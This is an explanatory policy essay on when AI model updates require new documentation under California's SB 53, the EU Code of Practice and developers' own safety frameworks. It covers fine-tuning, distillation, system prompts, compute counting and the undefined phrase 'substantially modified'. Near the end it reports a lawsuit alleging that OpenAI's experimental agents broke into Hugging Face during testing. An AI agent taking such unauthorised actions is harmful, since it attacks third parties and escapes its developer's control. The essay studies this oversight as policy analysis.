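# Which AI model updates require new legal documentation, and which get only a voluntary system card addendum or nothing

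## Kinds of model update and the documents that can follow them

AI companies keep changing their large models after launch. Some changes arrive as a point release, a named new version of an existing line, such as GPT-5.1 after GPT-5. Others reach users under the old name, and many of these involve no retraining, such as when the company swaps a filter, adds a tool or rewrites an instruction. For a major launch, the company normally publishes a system card, a document that reports the model's tests, risks and safeguards. It is much less settled when a later change needs its own document and who decides.

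The law now partly determines which model updates need new documentation. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires a developer to publish a report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" one. In the European Union, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model can become the provider of a new model if the fine-tuning uses enough compute, and companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice promise to keep a safety report for the regulator up to date. In all other cases, and to a fair extent in these, the developer decides what documentation an update gets.

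### Weights, training and version names

The core of a model is its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. SB 53 defines weights similarly, according to the copy of the statute in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies.

Most of a model's shaping happens in pre-training. The developer sets the model's weights to random numbers, has it predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing, and adjusts the weights after each batch of predictions to reduce the errors. The resulting model has learned a great deal but doesn't yet behave like an assistant. Developers call all later changes to the weights post-training. Fine-tuning continues the adjustment with a smaller, more targeted set of examples, such as good answers to customers' questions. In reinforcement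 learning, the model produces its own answers, a person or a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes reinforcement learning aimed at one fault, sycophancy, a chatbot's habit of flattering its user. OpenAI scored responses to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as the reward signal. On a fixed set of test conversations, the fast GPT-5 model scored 0.052 and the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145 (lower is better). Because these are two different models, the comparison doesn't show that the reward caused the whole drop.

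In distillation, a developer trains a small model to reproduce a larger model's outputs. The small model is faster and cheaper to run, and it keeps part of the larger model's ability. Its weights are new, though much of its behaviour comes from the larger model.

The same model name can refer to different models over time. A dated snapshot is a fixed set of weights that a developer keeps available under a name with a date in it. An alias is a name without a date, which the developer points at whichever snapshot is newest. A programmer who calls an alias in March and again in May may reach two different models without changing any code. Names in consumer apps work much like aliases. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers an update OpenAI deployed on October 3 of that year, compares the August 15 and October 3 versions of ChatGPT's default model, both of which appeared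 in the app as "GPT-5 Instant". One name can also cover two models on the same day. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT in August 2026, its coding product Codex stayed on the earlier version, so *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) distinguishes the two by month.

### Eight kinds of change

The table sorts changes by what someone does to the model or the service around it. The original provider is the company that trained the model and first placed it on the market. A downstream modifier is a company that changes a model that another company made.

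| Kind of change | What happens to the weights | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A newly pre-trained model | New weights | A developer trains a model from scratch and launches it as its next generation. |
| Further training by the original provider | Changed weights | A developer runs more reinforcement learning on its flagship and sells the result as a point release. |
| A smaller distilled model | New weights, and fewer of them | A developer trains a cheap model on its flagship's answers. |
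| New tools, longer context or more computing at use | No change | A chat model gains a web browser. |
| Changed safeguards or access | Usually no change | A developer opens a restricted model to the general public. |
| A changed system prompt | No change | A developer adds a standing instruction to flatter users less. |
| A changed serving setup (hardware, numerical precision, routing between models) | No retraining, though lower precision rounds the numbers | A developer moves a model to chips that store each weight in fewer bits. |
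| Fine-tuning by a downstream modifier | Changed weights, by another company's hand | A medical-software firm trains another company's model on clinical notes. |

Updates often combine several of these. On the day of the August 2026 update, OpenAI introduced a more capable model, widened access to it, and gave paying users a slider for how much effort ChatGPT spends on a response. That one announcement plausibly covers three rows of the table.

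It can be hard to tell from outside whether a small model was distilled, because developers can also train small models in other ways, and a name like "mini" doesn't show which method they used. Small models can still pose risks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers a flagship, Sol, and two cheaper models, Terra and Luna. OpenAI treated all three as "High" capability in both cybersecurity and biological and chemical risk under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rulebook for severe risks.

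The same weights can become more capable when a model is given more context, which is the amount of text it can take in at once, or more computing while it answers. For instance, ChatGPT's gpt-5-thinking-pro is gpt-5-thinking run with parallel computing while it answers. OpenAI judged its safety results for the ordinary setting to be "strong proxies" for the parallel one and did not rerun those evaluations. That judgement may well have been right, but readers of the system card cannot check it because nobody produced the figures that could confirm it.

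Safeguards are the classifiers, refusals, access limits and monitoring that a developer places in or around a model to prevent misuse. Training a model to refuse certain requests changes its weights, so it counts as further training by the original provider, whereas replacing a separate classifier that screens the model's inputs leaves the weights unchanged. Changes of access are also easy to overlook, because a new group of people gets to use the same model, perhaps with different protections. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks edits to companies' web pages, recorded an example in April 2026, when OpenAI updated its GPT-5.5 card a day after publishing it to add information about safeguards for offering the model through the API, the interface through which programmers use it.

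A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a developer puts before every conversation. In 2025, when a new version of GPT-4o turned out to be sycophantic, OpenAI withdrew it and adjusted the system prompt of the version that stayed in service. In its GPT-5 card, OpenAI described system prompts as easy to modify but more limited in their effect on outputs than changes in post-training. This sounds right as a general ranking, though OpenAI gave no numbers, and a single sentence in a prompt can still switch on a behaviour for every user at once.

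A changed serving setup is probably the least visible of the eight kinds of update. GPT-5 launched with a router that chooses which model answers each question, based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the tools it needs and what the user explicitly asks for. OpenAI trains the router continuously, on signals such as users switching models by hand, and sends users who exceed their usage limits to a mini version. The model that answers a given question can therefore change from one week to the next even if none of the models behind the router has changed.

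### Four documents and their readers

A system card, which some developers call a model card, is a public document whose form and length the developer chooses. Its readers include customers, researchers, journalists and, increasingly, regulators. A card describes a model at one moment, so cards go out of date. *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* (Tom's Guide) quotes OpenAI as writing that system cards "describe safety metrics at launch", which is why the company also opened a web page with continuing results. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI warned that its comparison figures for live models such as o3 came from the latest versions, and so might differ slightly from the figures it had published when those models launched.

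An addendum is a shorter document that updates an earlier system card for a changed or closely related model. It is for the same readers, who need the earlier card to understand it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) gives new baseline safety scores, states that the safeguards are largely those of GPT-5, and refers to the GPT-5 card for how the company assesses frontier capabilities. Developers choose the label themselves, and it's a poor guide to how much has changed. In a list of OpenAI's publications that ConductAtlas captured, GPT-5.2 appears as an "update" to the GPT-5 card, while GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, has its own card. In a later list, OpenAI's *Deployment safety*, GPT-6.1 Terra appears as an addendum to the GPT-6 Astra card.

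SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report on its website when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The statute defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Every report must give the developer's web address, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages and kinds of output it supports, its intended uses, and any restrictions on use. Only large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had over $500 million in revenue in the preceding year, must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and other steps taken under their published safety frameworks. A smaller company could therefore comply without reporting any tests. The statute, as AGORA reproduces it,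 also accepts a system card that contains the required items, so one document may mix legally required and voluntary content without showing which is which.

The EU Model Report goes to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models, and the public may never see it. The requirement comes from the safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice, which providers join by sending a signed form to the Commission. According to the text at artificialintelligenceact.eu, a signatory must justify in the report why the model's systemic risks (roughly, the large-scale dangers of the most capable models) are acceptable, and must name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It must also provide the system prompt, a description of the model versions in use, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation,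 and an outline of how it plans to develop the model over the next six months. The company may redact the AI Office's copy only where national-security law requires it, whereas SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets in their documents. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the chapter goes far beyond current industry practice, and said companies must run the chapter's risk process before a new model or "a significant update of an existing one".

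### The commitments of July 2023

A few developers already published system cards when the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI on July 21, 2023. The sixth of the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) was to publish reports for "all new significant model public releases within scope". The reports were to include the companies' safety evaluations, significant limits on performance, effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing.

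The promise to publish applies only to releases of models, although the commitment's heading refers to "model or system capabilities". Rewriting a system prompt or retraining a router isn't a new public release of a model in any ordinary sense. Further training by the original provider could count as one or not, depending on whether the company presents the result as a new model. Even a clear release must also be significant, and the commitments don't define "significant" or name anyone outside the company to decide which releases qualify.

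It is also unclear which models the commitments cover. Ee and O'Brien note in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the commitments explicitly target frontier models. The White House text limits them to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and mentions GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Titan among the models then released. If "current" means July 2023, the commitments cover practically every later flagship and, by now, many cheap models too. If the frontier moves with the industry, a company owes a report only when its release is more powerful than everything already on the market, which excludes most point releases and nearly all distilled models. The list of named models slightly favours the fixed reading.

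The companies meant the commitments to last until regulation covering substantially the same issues came into force. Before any such regulation took effect in California, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Governor Newsom had requested, concluded that the industry had not yet settled on norms for transparency. The legislature wrote a similar finding into SB 53, that not all developers' reporting was "consistent and sufficient". Anthropic, in its proposal for transparency rules, suggested that companies publish a system card for each new model and whenever they add "a substantial and new capability" to an existing one. That wording would cover a new tool that the 2023 pledge does not, but someone would still have to decide whether the capability it adds is substantial.

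## California's SB 53 and the "substantially modified" frontier model

Under the 2023 pledges, each company decided whether a release was significant enough to need a report. SB 53 turned part of those pledges into a legal duty, in force since January 1, 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The duty covers new frontier models and "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The statute uses a numerical threshold to define a frontier model but does not define "substantially modified".

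### Which models and companies the law covers

Section 22757.11(i), in AGORA's copy of the statute, counts a developer's later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications" toward the 10^26 operations that make a model a frontier model. Because the count is cumulative, a model that launched below the threshold can cross it later through further training.

Section 22757.11(h) defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model and who has used or intends to use the threshold amount of computing power to train it. The law therefore covers a company as soon as it starts a training run that it plans to take past the threshold, but the company doesn't have to publish a transparency report until it deploys a model.

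The definition of a frontier developer excludes nearly all downstream modifiers because it counts only the computing that the company itself has used. Suppose a medical-software firm takes a model that another company trained with 4×10^26 operations, fine-tunes it with 10^22, and sells the result. The modified model is probably a frontier model, because the original run counts toward its total. But the firm used only a ten-thousandth of the computing needed to be a frontier developer, so it doesn't have to produce a report, however much it changed the model's behaviour. The original provider doesn't have to either, because it didn't deploy the modified version. The phrase "the person has used" makes it hard to argue that the original run also counts toward the firm's total, even though the definition of a frontier model includes that run.

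It's different for a company that is already a frontier developer because of its own model. The reporting duty covers "an existing frontier model" and doesn't require the reporting company to have trained it. If such a company fine-tuned a rival's frontier model and released the result, it would appear to owe a report if the change was substantial, even if the fine-tuning used very little computing power.

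The statute adds up the revenue of affiliated companies to decide who is a large frontier developer, but its computing test doesn't mention affiliates. Under a literal reading, a subsidiary that fine-tunes and releases its parent's model might not be a frontier developer. I doubt a court would accept that reading, because the act requires courts to construe it liberally "to effectuate its purposes".

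### What counts as deployment

Section 22757.11(e) defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. The definition excludes access given mainly so that the third party can help develop or evaluate the model. A developer can therefore send an updated model to outside testers without publishing anything.

A developer can also use the updated model internally for as long as it likes. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large frontier developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, which the public doesn't see. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing that July, describes an earlier draft that would have made developers publish these assessments.

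A preview for a handful of paying customers is probably a deployment, since the customers are third parties using the model. A live experiment, in which a developer serves a new version to a small share of its users to compare it with the old one, is harder to classify because it both provides a product and evaluates the model. Which purpose is primary depends on the facts, and the developer holds most of the evidence. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for company lawyers, advises them to identify every use that may constitute "deployment".

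Opening a restricted model to the general public seems to require no new report, because the company has already deployed the model and hasn't modified it. The restrictions on use listed in the original report may now be wrong, but the statute doesn't separately require the company to correct it.

### The report for an update

The developer must publish the report before or when it deploys the model. The required contents are the same for a modified model as for a new one, so the developer doesn't have to describe what it changed, compare the new version with the old, or explain why it considered the change substantial. For a company with revenue below $500 million, the report on an update could be little more than the old report with a new release date.

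A large frontier developer's report must also cover catastrophic risk, but whether an update gets a new assessment depends on the company's framework. The July 2025 draft came closer to requiring one. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it would have required a developer to explain how it decides that a modification is large enough "to conduct additional assessments and publish a transparency report". The enacted version of that requirement mentions the disclosures but not additional assessments.

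An addendum should satisfy the law on the same terms as a system card, but one that omits some required items and refers readers to the original card is less safe. The statute calls for a report "containing all of the following", and has no provision for incorporating an older document. (The July draft did let developers reuse an earlier answer if the reasoning behind it hadn't materially changed. That clause is gone too.)

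### What "substantially" might measure

SB 53 does not define "substantially modified", although the legislature defined a similar phrase in AB 2013, its 2024 law on training data. A developer or judge has to infer its meaning from the rest of SB 53, where the evidence conflicts.

One could measure the change by its effect on catastrophic risk, the subject of the act. SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a biological weapon attack. On this reading, a brief round of fine-tuning would be substantial if it removed a model's refusals to help with such weapons, but a much longer run that improved its poetry would not.

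The change could also be measured by what the model does. If a developer trains a text model to produce images, its transparency report no longer lists the right kinds of output, even if the risk hasn't changed. This reading makes more sense for smaller frontier developers, whose reports needn't cover catastrophic risk, while the risk-based reading better fits the reports of large developers. A court might well accept either kind of change as substantial.

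The wording of SB 53 gives little support for using computing power to decide whether a model has been "substantially modified", even though the statute uses it to define a frontier model. The rule for counting operations refers to "material modifications", while the reporting duty refers to a "substantially modified" version. Lawyers usually presume that a legislature means different things by different words, so a modification that adds to the count doesn't necessarily require a report.

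Under SB 53, a developer that adds a browser or replaces a classifier doesn't seem to have modified the model, because the statute separates the model from the software around it. To deploy a model can mean to make it available for "combination with other software", and the definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm from such a combination if the model itself didn't materially contribute. The text leaves some doubt, since it defines an AI model as "an engineered or machine-based system", which is broad enough to include a system prompt or a filter.

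### Who decides whether a change is substantial

Section 22757.12(a)(6) requires each large frontier developer to describe in its frontier AI framework how it determines when its models are "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". The statute sets no minimum standard for that description, and developers' written criteria differ.

The text of SB 53 suggests that the developer's own criterion is not the legal test for "substantially modified". The provision on reports expressly ties risk assessments to the developer's framework, but it doesn't tie that phrase to it. And a modification can be "enough to require disclosures" only if something outside the framework requires them. On this reading, a court would decide what the phrase means, and the framework only shows how the developer applies it. If the criterion were the legal test, a company could narrow its own duty by writing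 a lax one. Still, a judge with no other standard would probably start from the published criterion, particularly if it looked reasonable.

The criterion binds the developer because the law requires large frontier developers to comply with their own frameworks. A specific criterion, such as a promise to publish a new report after any increase above a stated score, binds a company more tightly than a promise to use its judgment, which it could hardly break. The company may also change the criterion, and then has 30 days to publish the new framework with a justification. It could therefore release an update under a looser criterion before anyone outside the company had read it.

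Smaller frontier developers don't have to publish a framework. They must still report on a substantially modified model, but each can decide case by case what counts as a substantial modification and doesn't have to explain its method. Civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers. The remaining constraints on smaller developers are fairly weak: the reporting duty itself, the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk, and the protection for employees who report violations. Size depends on revenue in the preceding calendar year, so a company whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2026 counts as small until 2027.

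### Three updates and their arithmetic

The table applies the counting rule to three hypothetical updates, with two variations that change the result.

| Update | Operations that count | Frontier model? | Is a report due on deployment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer applies 3×10^25 of reinforcement learning to a base of 8×10^25 | 1.1×10^26 | Yes, for the first time | Yes |
| Variation: 2×10^24 of fine-tuning on a base of 9.9×10^25 | 1.01×10^26 | Yes, for the first time | Yes |
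| A developer applies 10^24 of further training to a model of 4×10^26 | 4.01×10^26 | Yes, as before | Only if the change is substantial |
| A developer distils a separate small model with 2×10^25 | 2×10^25 | Apparently not | Apparently not |
| Variation: it cuts down the 4×10^26 model itself and retrains it with 2×10^25 | 4.2×10^26 | Probably | Probably |

The model that starts at 8×10^25 operations isn't a frontier model at launch, so its developer may release it without a report. The reinforcement learning takes the total past 10^26 and produces a new frontier model, so the developer then owes a report whether or not the modification is substantial. The fine-tuning in the variation triggers the duty for the same reason, although it adds only about 2 percent to the training compute.

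The result can depend on which computing the developer counts. In reinforcement learning, much of the computing may go into generating the answers that the developer then scores. If generation took 2.5×10^25 of the 3×10^25 operations and the developer counted only the remainder, its total would be 8.5×10^25, which is under the threshold. The statute includes "computing for" reinforcement learning, which most naturally covers the whole process, but the text doesn't say so expressly.

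**A small update to a large model.** The extra training here is a quarter of one percent of the original, and the model was already far above the computing threshold. The developer owes a new report only if the update "substantially" modifies the model. The percentage is a poor guide to that, since a short, targeted round of training can change a model's behavior more than a long, unfocused one. A developer that looked only at computing would publish nothing, even though testing for dangerous capabilities might show that it owed a report.

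The name of an update may also matter, because the law covers any "new" frontier model and doesn't define "new" either. A company that sells an update as a new model will find it awkward to argue later that it wasn't one, which gives companies a mild incentive to keep the old name.

Updates can also accumulate. Forty rounds of 10^24 operations each add up to 4×10^25, a tenth of the original training compute. No single round may look substantial if the developer compares each version with the one just before it, but the changes add up if it compares each version with the last one it reported on. SB 53 counts compute cumulatively toward the 10^26 threshold but has no equivalent rule for modifications.

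Training the small distilled model took 2×10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. The rule adds later training to the original run when a developer modifies "a preceding foundation model". Distillation doesn't modify the teacher, so the teacher's own 4×10^26 training operations don't count toward the small model's total. There is a stronger case for counting the operations the teacher uses to write the small model's training examples. A common approximation is two operations per parameter for each token, so a teacher with a trillion active parameters that wrote ten trillion tokens would use about 2×10^25 operations. Including these would double the small model's total but still leave it well below the threshold.

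The variation has a different result because the developer starts from the teacher's weights, deletes some of them and retrains the rest. This looks like a modification of a preceding model, so the original run counts. The law could therefore cover one small model but not another of the same size and ability because of how their developer made them, and a customer would have no way to tell which was which.

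### How the wording came about

California's legislature had tried a numerical test before, in SB 1047, which it passed in 2024. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3×10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, created a new covered model. A copy fine-tuned with less remained a "derivative", and the original developer had to take reasonable care over what its derivatives could do.

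Under that test, the 10^24 update in the table would clearly not have counted as a new covered model, because it uses a thirtieth of the computing needed. A company could also have known this before it started training. But a compute threshold misses changes that use little computing and have large effects, and it becomes outdated quickly as training methods improve. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. In his veto message, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, he wrote that any effective framework "needs to keep pace with the technology itself".

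SB 53 followed in 2025 and left the phrase undefined. The July draft already required a report on any "substantially modified version of an existing foundation model", but it covered more models than the enacted law. A company that trained one model above 10^26 operations became a "large developer" and then had to report on its other foundation models too, regardless of their training compute. A distilled model trained with 2×10^25 operations by such a company would have needed a report. By September the bill's author had accepted amendments "excluding foundation models that do not meet the compute threshold", as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's second analysis put it. This history makes it even harder to argue that the enacted law covers small distilled models.

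The July draft also would have let the Attorney General issue regulations, but only to update the definition of a "large developer", not to define "substantially modified". The September amendments removed that power and instead had the Department of Technology make recommendations to the legislature. They also dropped the independent audits that, starting in 2030, would have checked whether developers followed their own protocols. An auditor could have compared a developer's criterion for modified models with its actual releases.

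### Penalties and false statements

A large frontier developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish a required report, breaks its own framework, or makes a statement that the act prohibits. The September amendments cut this maximum from $10 million. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is about 0.2 percent of a year's revenue, and for the largest it's negligible. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. As the National Law Review summary notes, the act gives customers and competitors no right to sue over a missing report.

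The ban on false statements extends beyond the required documents to voluntary ones, such as a system card addendum or a blog post about an update. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its frontier models or about how it manages that risk. Large frontier developers also may not make such statements about their compliance with their frameworks. A developer has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances.

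The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk applies even to an addendum that a company had no duty to publish. For example, a company would break the law if its addendum for an update it didn't consider substantial said that the update doesn't increase the risk of cyberattacks, when its test results showed an increase in risk that the act counts as catastrophic. A false claim that the model flatters users less would fall outside the ban, because flattery is unrelated to catastrophic risk as the act defines it. A company that publishes nothing about an update makes no statement that could be false, so the ban slightly discourages companies from writing voluntary documents, though it improves the ones they do write.

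### Guidance and enforcement so far

SB 53 gives no state agency the power to issue a binding definition of "substantially modified". The Office of Emergency Services may make rules, but only to accept equivalent federal standards for incident reporting. The Department of Technology must review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", and send the legislature recommendations by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. Its recommendations could still affect updates indirectly, because the definition of a frontier model includes the rule for counting later training. The department could, for instance, recommend counting a teacher model's compute.

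Legal commentary hasn't clarified what "substantially modified" means. The Mondaq guide advises companies to settle the meaning of undefined terms such as "discover", which determines when the deadline for reporting an incident starts to run. On updates, it only reminds them to confirm their obligations for "new or substantially modified" models.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in November, is the most extensive study of the law's implementation. It describes SB 53 as an approach that trusts companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, and lets government check their claims. Its summary gives examples of early choices that will shape the law for years: which companies to cover, how detailed the frameworks should be, and how to triage information about incidents. The trigger for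 modified models isn't among these examples, but the choice about frameworks directly affects it, because a framework with little detail can leave a developer's criterion too vague to enforce.

The state's ability to check compliance is doubtful. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), objected that the law has "no systematic way to verify compliance". Enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions. The objection is especially strong for updates. Anyone can notice that a company launched a new flagship without a report, but noticing a missing report on a modified model requires knowing that the model changed and enough about the change to call it substantial. Employees who assess the risk of critical safety incidents are the most likely to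 know, and the act forbids frontier developers from retaliating against them for reporting a violation to the Attorney General.

California's best-known action against a frontier developer so far rests on other laws. On November 16, 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over a July cyberattack in which the company's experimental agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and a public-nuisance provision, but not SB 53. The case mainly concerns how OpenAI tested its models, so it probably won't settle when an update needs a report. A watchdog group did accuse OpenAI of breaching SB 53 in a separate complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model.

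In California's lawsuit against OpenAI, Bonta is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law, which covers "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices", as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) explains. Failing to publish a report that SB 53 requires is arguably an unlawful practice. If courts agreed, the state would have a way to penalize the smaller frontier developers that SB 53's own penalties don't cover.

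The dispute also shows how hard it can be to get facts from a company. The Attorney General's complaint alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI told CBS News, in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, that it had engaged constructively with his office and that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. No court has ruled on the claims. An Attorney General trying to show that an unannounced update was substantial would need much the same kind of internal evidence.

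California may tighten its rules before anyone tests the phrase "substantially modified" in court. In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, but neither requires a developer to undergo an audit, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Days later he ordered a group of experts to propose changes to state law. The options included independent verification of frameworks and transparency reports, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026).

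The experts' recommendations, which Newsom released on November 18, go further, calling for the state to set baseline standards and require independent testing "through all stages of model training, development, and deployment", according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Testing throughout deployment could cover a modified model whether or not its developer considered the change substantial. These are still only proposals. Legislators can introduce bills from December 7, CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reported.

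## How developers' own frameworks decide what counts as substantial

For now, the closest thing to a working definition of "substantially modified" is whatever each large frontier developer writes in its own framework under clause (a)(6) of California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that Anthropic was the first major company to publish its plan, on December 19, 2025. xAI (2025) followed with a framework dated December 30, and xAI (2026) issued a new version in June. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) described as "focused on specific regulatory obligations", came out on May 28. Version 2 of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers much of the same material.

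The table shows how four of these frameworks deal with model updates. Google's and Meta's give a test, and OpenAI's and xAI's don't.

| Framework | What makes an update count | Any number? | Who decides | Could an outsider check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, April 2026 | A gain in capability that could undermine the case for the model's risk being acceptable | No | Internal reviewers, whom Google doesn't identify | No, the comparison happens inside Google |
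| Meta, version 2 | Much more computing, a crossed risk threshold, or a material gain in a dangerous capability, including through tools | No | The Director of Alignment and Risk, under the Chief AI Officer | In part: new tools are visible, but computing and test results usually aren't |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | No test for California. For models under the EU AI Act, anything that materially undermines the case for acceptable risk | Only a date: a check every six months | Not stated | No |
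| xAI, June 2026 | No test. An updated model "may" get a small evaluation | Only a date: a full assessment at least once a year | Not stated | No |

### The tests at Google and Meta

Google counts an update as substantial only if the new version has meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance, and Google believes that the increase could materially undermine its justification for accepting the model's risks. Google compares the versions when a post-training run ends, looking at the model's origin and size, the kinds of data it handles, and its scores on general benchmarks. If the new version looks stronger, Google may run light versions of its dangerous-capability tests to confirm that the model is still below the levels it associates with significant or severe harm. If the gain could undermine the earlier justification, Google gives the version the same full assessment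 as a new model.

Google compares an updated model with the last version that had a full assessment. The comparison therefore includes the combined effect of all the small updates since that assessment, even if there have been forty.

But the test only covers gains in capability. Fine-tuning that weakened a model's refusals without making it more capable would not meet the first condition, even though the resulting model could be more dangerous to release. Google reviews its safeguards elsewhere in the framework, but it doesn't treat their loss as a substantial modification of the model.

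Google defines frontier models as those whose general capabilities "near or exceed those of other Google models", so an old flagship can stop qualifying as newer models overtake it. Under SB 53, a frontier model remains one however old it gets. Google may apply its comparison to non-frontier models, but doesn't promise to.

It's less clear what the public gets when an update meets Google's test. Under the framework, meeting the test leads to a new internal assessment. The section on disclosures covers only sharing information with governments when a model poses an unmitigated risk to public safety. The framework doesn't state that the same test determines when Google must publish a transparency report, so readers have to infer it.

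Meta ties its criteria directly to publication. It promises a "preparedness report" covering risk assessments, test results and safeguards for each frontier release, and lists the circumstances that call for one. Meta will publish a report for a model it has pre-trained from scratch, and for a significant update that uses substantially more computing than the last version with a report or that crosses one of Meta's risk thresholds. It will also publish one when significant changes materially increase a released model's capabilities in the areas it tracks, which are chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity and loss of control. It may also publish a report whenever it thinks one is appropriate.

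The third of these goes further than SB 53, which probably doesn't count an added tool as a modification. Meta's examples of significant changes include new tools, code execution and "agent scaffolding", the software that lets a model carry out long tasks. Meta also promises to update a report when circumstances materially alter its earlier risk assessment, such as releasing the weights of a previously closed model. That wording would cover the weakened refusals that Google's test misses.

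The computing criterion is weaker than it looks. Meta counts computing cumulatively from the last version with a published report, but it doesn't define a "substantial increase", and even the previous section's forty small updates would increase the total by only a tenth. If Meta meant a doubling, post-training would almost never meet this criterion, and whether such an update counted as substantial would depend on the capability criterion.

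Meta says it will publish its report "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment", while SB 53 requires the report before or at deployment. Before Meta tries an experimental version on a limited percentage of users, it assesses the version if it is reasonably likely to be more capable in a dangerous area than earlier ones, but it publishes the findings only with the eventual full release. If a court decided that such a trial was a deployment, the report would be late.

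Neither company relies on the version name. Google says it treats two versions as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same foundational training run, whatever it calls them.

Meta is clearer than Google about who is responsible. Its Director of Alignment and Risk answers for the preparedness reports, and its Chief AI Officer supervises the process and approves deployments. Google refers to legal, compliance and safety reviews. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of the research organisation GovAI, welcomes Google's comparison of versions but objects that the governance section doesn't identify who makes which decisions or who can block a deployment. This objection is especially relevant to updates, because when Google decides that a new version isn't a substantial modification, outsiders don't see the benchmark results or learn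 who made the decision.

### Frameworks without a usable test

OpenAI presents its Frontier Governance Framework as the document that SB 53 requires, but the framework gives no test for when a modified model needs a new transparency report. The closest passage covers models subject to the EU AI Act. OpenAI will update the Model Report for these models if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the model's risks has been materially undermined, for example because further post-training has materially changed the model's capabilities.

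The EU passage applies only to models under the EU act, and it fits SB 53's deadline poorly because OpenAI plans to update the report after finishing a risk assessment and doesn't promise to do so before releasing the changed model. The passage could still be read as the California test too, since OpenAI treats the Model Report and SB 53's transparency report as the same thing and presumably sells most of its models in both places.

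OpenAI will consider every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, but it won't treat an update as necessary if, for example, it plans to release a more capable model within a month. SB 53 has no such exemption for models that are about to be superseded.

OpenAI also says that it may "from time to time" run lighter evaluations, including when it releases an updated model, to find out whether it needs to update a report. It doesn't specify which results would lead to an update. The framework's section on change management doesn't cover this either, because it is about changes to the framework, not to models.

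The xAI framework of June 2026 has very similar wording. Under it, xAI "may" run smaller evaluations when it releases an updated model, when there is a serious incident, or when the model is used in riskier ways. These evaluations could show that an "evaluation report" needs updating, but xAI gives no standard for deciding that and doesn't promise to publish the result.

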